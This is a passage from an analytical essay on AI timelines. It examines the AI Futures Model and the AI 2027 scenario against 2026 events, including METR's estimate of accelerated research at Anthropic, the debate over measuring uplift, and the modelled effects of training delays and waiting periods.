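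Kwa also made at least seven changes at once, some pushing the date later and some earlier. If two large effects cancelled out, the median would be the same as if both effects were small. Removing parts of the larger model one at a time, as the reader did with the bottleneck, would distinguish these cases.

Kwa's simplification preserved the median but narrowed the spread. Before adjustment, Lifland's settings for the larger model did not give a 90% chance of an Automated Coder until 2062, whereas most of Kwa's simulations reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s. So the larger model's late dates depend on parts that Kwa removed, particularly the time-horizon parameters. Removing them was an improvement if the wide range reflected only the difficulty of using time horizons to predict when AI will automate research, but not if it reflected real ignorance about that date.

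### Can uplift be measured more tightly?

Kwa took the second view, arguing that even rough estimates of uplift can give much narrower ranges than time horizons can. One of the AI Futures modellers doubted this in the comments and found the model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa replied that an all-things-considered forecast would certainly be less confident, but had no well-considered probabilities to offer. After talking, the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026, though they may not have agreed on how likely that was.

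Another commenter objected that Kwa treated removing a source of uncertainty as an improvement in itself, even though precise models tend to make people overconfident. Kwa answered that modellers shouldn't artificially widen a model's range to match a vaguer overall view, because the difference usually comes from factors the model leaves out. Keeping the two separate is fair if readers see both forecasts, but Kwa published only the model's.

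Part of the difficulty is that "uplift" can mean two things. In Kwa's model, an uplift of 1.6 means that having AI is like having 1.6 times as many people, not that everyone works 1.6 times as fast. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, having 1.6 times as many engineers is only equivalent to having the same number work 1.26 times as fast. If a survey doesn't specify which meaning applies, its answers could mix the two.

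Past data do little to settle the dispute. In the original note, Kwa wrote that a backtest was probably not feasible, because the model's main effect is the automation of AI research and there was hardly any before 2025. In the comments, Kwa argued that this absence is itself evidence against very late dates, because if AI gave little help at the start of 2025 and substantial help a year later, automation must be rising steeply.

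As an example, Kwa took the AI Futures Project's estimate that uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, which corresponds to 37.5% automation, and assumed that automation was at most 20% a year earlier. The ratio of automated to remaining tasks would then have risen 2.4-fold in a year, from 0.25 to 0.6. If the same curve continued, AI would automate 95% of AI research at a time horizon of about 14 years, far below the 125 years in Lifland's settings. Kwa thought this should bring the date before about 2045 even if time horizons grow only exponentially.

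The modeller answered that there was very little evidence about current uplift, its trend or the shape of the curve. The modeller also pointed out that the AI Futures Model then used time horizons, rather than the automation curve, to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Evidence of a steep curve would therefore not have changed that requirement. The August revision changed this by letting forecasters derive the requirement from uplift.

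The partial backtest is also very sensitive to the estimate of uplift. The modeller mentioned that the figure of 1.6 was out of date and should have been 1.8. The table keeps Kwa's 20% for January 2025, takes different values for January 2026 from within Kwa's own range, and assumes that the ratio keeps growing at the same rate:

| Uplift in January 2026 | Share automated | Yearly growth of the ratio | 99% automation |
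|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 25% | 1.3-fold | Late 2045 |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 2.4-fold | Late 2031 |
| 1.8 | 44% | 3.2-fold | Early 2030 |
| 2 | 50% | 4-fold | Spring 2029 |

Automation below 20% in January 2025 would make every date earlier. Even so, the spread of more than 16 years is almost as wide as the two-decade spread from varying d in the larger model. Uplift gives a narrow forecast only if somebody can measure it to within a few tenths at two different dates. Kwa hoped for proof of a steep trend by the second or third quarter of 2026, but estimates of uplift at Anthropic alone still ranged from about 1.55, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, to about 2.5, the central estimate in Kwa (2026) that July.

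## The forecasts tested against events in 2026

No AI company has yet announced an Automated Coder, so nobody can score the forecasts of that milestone. But forecasters also made predictions about 2025 and 2026, and the AI 2027 scenario contains more of these, in more detail, than most forecasts.

### How fast the AI 2027 scenario came true

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the AI 2027 scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June. It reached that valuation in October, after about six months instead of two, so its pace was roughly a third.

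Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Different ways of averaging the categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, which they considered a worse indicator.

The single figure covers very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph on the AI 2027 website.

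Uplift, the amount AI was helping researchers, was far behind the scenario's prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of it for early 2025, so their figure for the end of the year was close to their original figure for the start. One critic pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65% grade. This is a serious weakness in the grade, because the scenario's later chapters depend on uplift.

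Dividing the scenario's timings by the relative pace of progress gives revised dates. The scenario has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these would take 32 and 51 months, which moves them to late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the same range, then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

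They raised the grade to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. Some of the increase came from new data, but they had also dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench. The higher grade therefore doesn't by itself show that events were catching up with the scenario. They also judged that the scenario's chapter on coding automation in early 2026 was accurate, but not its chapter on mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects.

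The result also depends on the kind of work the grader looks at. Naam compared the scenario's 80% horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work, and found the scenario's horizons more than 100 times longer than either company's. AI can therefore be on schedule by METR's tests but far behind on the messier work the scenario is about.

### How other forecasters did

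In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

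| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
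| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd attributes some of these errors to often picking a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. The fast trend continued. Todd also misread low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%.

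Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. His revenue comparison supports this independently, but the 70% to 90% figure he also relies on comes from the scenario's own authors. The table's six rows are not separate tests, because nearly all the outcomes come from one period of fast progress, when anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have scored well. Cautious forecasts did well on other questions. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

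This is a weak test of a formal model, because the scenario's dates did not come from the timelines model. The scenario's accuracy is therefore stronger evidence for its authors' judgement than for their equations. A harder test of the model's successor came in November.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

From August to October 2026 a small team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, concluding that Anthropic was improving its systems' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

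The public evidence comes mostly from a single index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' systems gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

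METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. But METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

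The estimate depends a good deal on unreleased systems. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public systems alone also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The internal systems rule that out, but a combination of a jump and acceleration remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matches METR's graph quite well.

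### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Model predicts how much AI itself speeds up progress, so Lifland and colleagues needed only AI's part of the doubling, which they put at 1.7. Two simple calculations give about that number. If the causes add together, AI contributes 80% of the extra speed, for a pace of 1 + 0.8, or 1.8. If they multiply each other, AI's part is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Starting from the measured 1.9 instead of 2, the same calculations give 1.72 and 1.67.

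The uncertainty in METR's estimate carries over to the first calculation. With the same 80%, METR's low figure of 1.3 gives an AI-driven pace of 1.24, and its high figure of 3 gives 2.6.

A pace of 1.7 requires much more than a 1.7-fold uplift. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on training computation as well as software. If each normally supplies half of the growth, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If software supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three.

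Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, leaving harder ones. Cotra therefore thinks that doubling progress today might take an uplift of about ten, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. The same calculation for progress 1.7 times as fast, without the allowance for harder ideas, gives an uplift of roughly four to six.

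Few people had expected this. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven pace of at least 1.7 by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027, so events were now five months ahead of it on AI's contribution to research. The February grading had found events furthest behind the scenario on that measure.

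### Keeping only the runs that matched

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They left the program and its input ranges as they were in August, and used the new evidence to select among the simulated histories:

1. Run the Monte Carlo simulation as usual. Each run produces a complete history, including the AI-driven pace in every month.
2. Discard the runs whose pace in November 2026 doesn't match 1.7. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 runs in every 10,000 would have reached that pace at all.
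3. Read off the date at which each surviving run reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher, and take the median.

The result was February 2027, only three months away. In August, Kokotajlo had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The date is so early because, in the median surviving run, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and from that point the model's feedback loop takes little time. That starting point is not absurd, since in August Halstead had mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

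They then added a second condition, that the AI-driven pace had been 1.2 in May 2026. This made the forecast later, because most of the runs that matched only the November figure were rising faster than the second condition allows. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that AI's contribution, the part above 1, grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. A run that was at only 1.1 in May had to go from 0.1 to 0.7, doubling every 2.1 months, and would keep rising faster after November.

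The simpler extrapolations gave later dates than the filtered model with its single condition:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, pace of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
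| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| A small model by Tom Davidson | 2027, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating |

The taste and uplift extrapolations leave out further help from AI, so their dates are likely to be too late. The taste-based date still moved earlier, because the recent rate is well above the historical one. The third row has two dates because the result depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. If employees' reports of uplift are accurate, the method gives December. If AI gave no meaningful help then, the whole speed-up happened within the past year, and the steeper rise gives July.

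Most of these six methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their results are not all independent. But they do show that a forecast can reach dates in 2027 and 2028 without the full model. In their all-things-considered forecasts, every author thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

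Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and thought that people shouldn't have needed METR to tell them. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in a publication about six weeks before METR's report.

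### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the inputs and the equations but reached no firm conclusion, and they call their analysis highly preliminary. The first possible cause they list concerns coding by AI that is close to the level of an Automated Coder.

In the earlier example from the model, AI does 90% of coding tasks, with unlimited AI labour for them. Coders then work 5.6 times as fast, but a shortage of chips limits the speedup in experiments to 1.8 times. If software supplies half of progress, the overall pace is (1.8 + 1)/2, or 1.4. Reaching 1.7 would take a 2.4-fold gain in software research. So if METR is right, AI coding helps more at that stage than the model allows, chips limit research less than it assumes, or AI has begun to improve the choice of experiments. If chips are a weaker limit, progress should stay faster all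 the way to superintelligence, whereas extra help with coding matters less once AI does nearly all of it.

The model could also have been nearly right and the measurement wrong. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed that Anthropic had merely caught up with a speed-up from 2024. Progress across the industry roughly doubled its pace that year, when developers began training systems to reason at length. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's systems, and Anthropic's showed none at the time. Anthropic's systems sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. If a second cause had been added to the first, the best systems overall should have sped up twice, but they have not.

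Two findings fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning systems. METR's estimate also drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers, though METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The catch-up explanation doesn't by itself account for why METR, which has seen the redacted evidence, thinks AI now sustains the faster pace, but outsiders can't check that judgement.

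### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings. Less than three weeks later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that people had moved their forecasts too far.

One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but not in the computation used for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment computation relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He expects experiment computation to matter about as much as uplift.

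That may be too strong. If every further doubling also multiplied the pace by 1.24, experiment computation would have to reach about three times its trend level to explain half of a twofold acceleration. It is also debatable whether the extra experiments should count as AI's contribution, since according to Tadepalli the company bought them because AI had made its researchers faster. Whether an acceleration comes from extra computation or better AI still matters for a forecast. A company can move chips from other uses to experiments only until it runs out of chips to move, so an acceleration that depends on this will fade, while one that comes from better AI can continue as the AI speeds up the research that improves it.

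Tadepalli also doubts the reports of uplift. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest system sped up their work, and by October the figure had reached 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra noted that they agreed well with the uplift of about ten that the doubling seemed to need. Tadepalli's own explainer had used an uplift of seven, which Greenblatt's model converts to an AI-driven pace of about 1.6.

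Tadepalli now thinks that an uplift of seven has absurd implications. Under the square-root rule, which the AI Futures Model also uses, making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many of them. Anthropic should then prefer losing 48 of every 49 researchers, or 98%, to losing its best AI. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and their median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Making up for that loss is equivalent to multiplying the remaining headcount by 1/0.6, or 1.67. The square root of 1.67 gives an uplift of 1.3, which implies an overall pace of only 1.10 to 1.12.

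OpenAI's question understates the total uplift because GPT-5.2 was already useful. This is less of a problem because METR's baseline was also a period when researchers had some help from AI. But the answers come from a different company, and Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3.

Other evidence lies between the two extremes. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, so asking about speed produces a higher estimate than asking about value. METR's own staff, who knew of past gaps between perceived and real gains, gave the lowest figures. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already judged an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because so few people took part. Kwa used the amount of code merged instead of self-reports. Anthropic's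 contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In every model he tried, this increase implied an uplift of more than two, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. An uplift slightly above two is too high to match OpenAI's survey and too low to match METR's doubling.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks during the autumn. If help from the best internal AI decided who led, a company with weaker internal systems should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the public systems don't show how far apart the internal ones are.

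His most important objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that automates this research would soon outperform experts in every other field. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that AI speeds up AI research but doubt that expert performance in other fields would soon follow, because they think progress there will wait for data that can only be collected in the outside world. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly build an AI that can do everything else. METR's evidence doesn't favour either view, and neither does the filter, because every surviving run uses the same equations to get from one milestone to the other. The forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher therefore has some new evidence behind it, while the 35% to 65% for the later milestone depends much more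 on the model.

### Filtering a model that has just failed

Discarding the runs that contradict an observation is a standard way to apply Bayes' rule to a simulation. It is correct if the equations are right and the input ranges include the true values. Events with a 4% probability sometimes happen, and someone who tracks 25 such quantities should expect to see one on average.

But a surprise of this size should lower confidence in the model as well as shift its output. Suppose a reader in August thought it 80% likely that the model was sound. A pace like November's had a 3% chance if the model was sound, and the reader would have given it 20% if some part of the model was wrong. After the observation, the weights are 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 for a sound model and 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040 for a flawed one, so the chance that the model is sound has fallen from 80% to 38%. (The 20% is invented, but any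 figure well above 3% has a similar effect.) The filtered median of February 2027 applies only if the model is sound, so it contains no information about what to expect if the model is wrong, which now has a 62% chance.

The surviving runs also come from the edge of the distribution, where several inputs happen to favour fast feedback at once. If the real cause was something the program doesn't contain, such as a late gain from reasoning training, these runs reached the observed number through a different mechanism, and their steep growth afterwards results from how they were selected. The program includes no milder explanation, because only AI's help can raise the AI-driven pace in a run.

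The filter also treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. Suppose runs with a pace of 1.3 were ten times as common in August as runs with 1.7, and a true pace of 1.3 was a quarter as likely as a true pace of 1.7 to produce METR's result. Then 1.3 would still be two and a half times as likely as 1.7. A modeller can allow for measurement error by keeping all the runs and weighting each by how well it fits the evidence, given the size of that error. Because METR's estimate is so rough, this would bring back many slower runs and give a later median.

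The effect of the May condition also supports this. One more rough estimate was enough to move the median, so February 2027 was not a stable result. Lifland and colleagues seem to have treated it accordingly, since they published it next to the simpler methods and didn't adopt it as their own forecast. Used this way, the filter is informative because it shows that, if METR's figure is right, the August assumptions imply a date far earlier than anyone on the team had believed. A reader can keep the August dates only by rejecting the assumptions or the figure.

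### What a six-week delay is worth

At the end of November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's modelling. He thinks the true delay to those capabilities is slightly longer.

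Someone who had only forecast "2027" could not have answered this question, and might have guessed six weeks. The effect is so small in the model because Anthropic's staff and its existing AI keep improving the software during the pause, and the postponed training run then benefits from what they have learned.

Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. According to Lifland, these waits would matter more if they applied throughout the period in which AI takes over research. The 14-day wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a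 half to five months.

Because the model is public, Gould and Bostock (2026) could use it to study the same question in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not.

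These numbers come from the same program that gave November's events less than a 4% chance. Comparing two policies is still safer than forecasting a date, because an error that makes every run of the program too slow affects both policies and partly cancels. An error about how much progress depends on new training runs would not cancel. Until August the program let better software take effect without any new training, so it could not have represented the delay properly. The figure of two to three days depends on how well the modellers have since fixed this.
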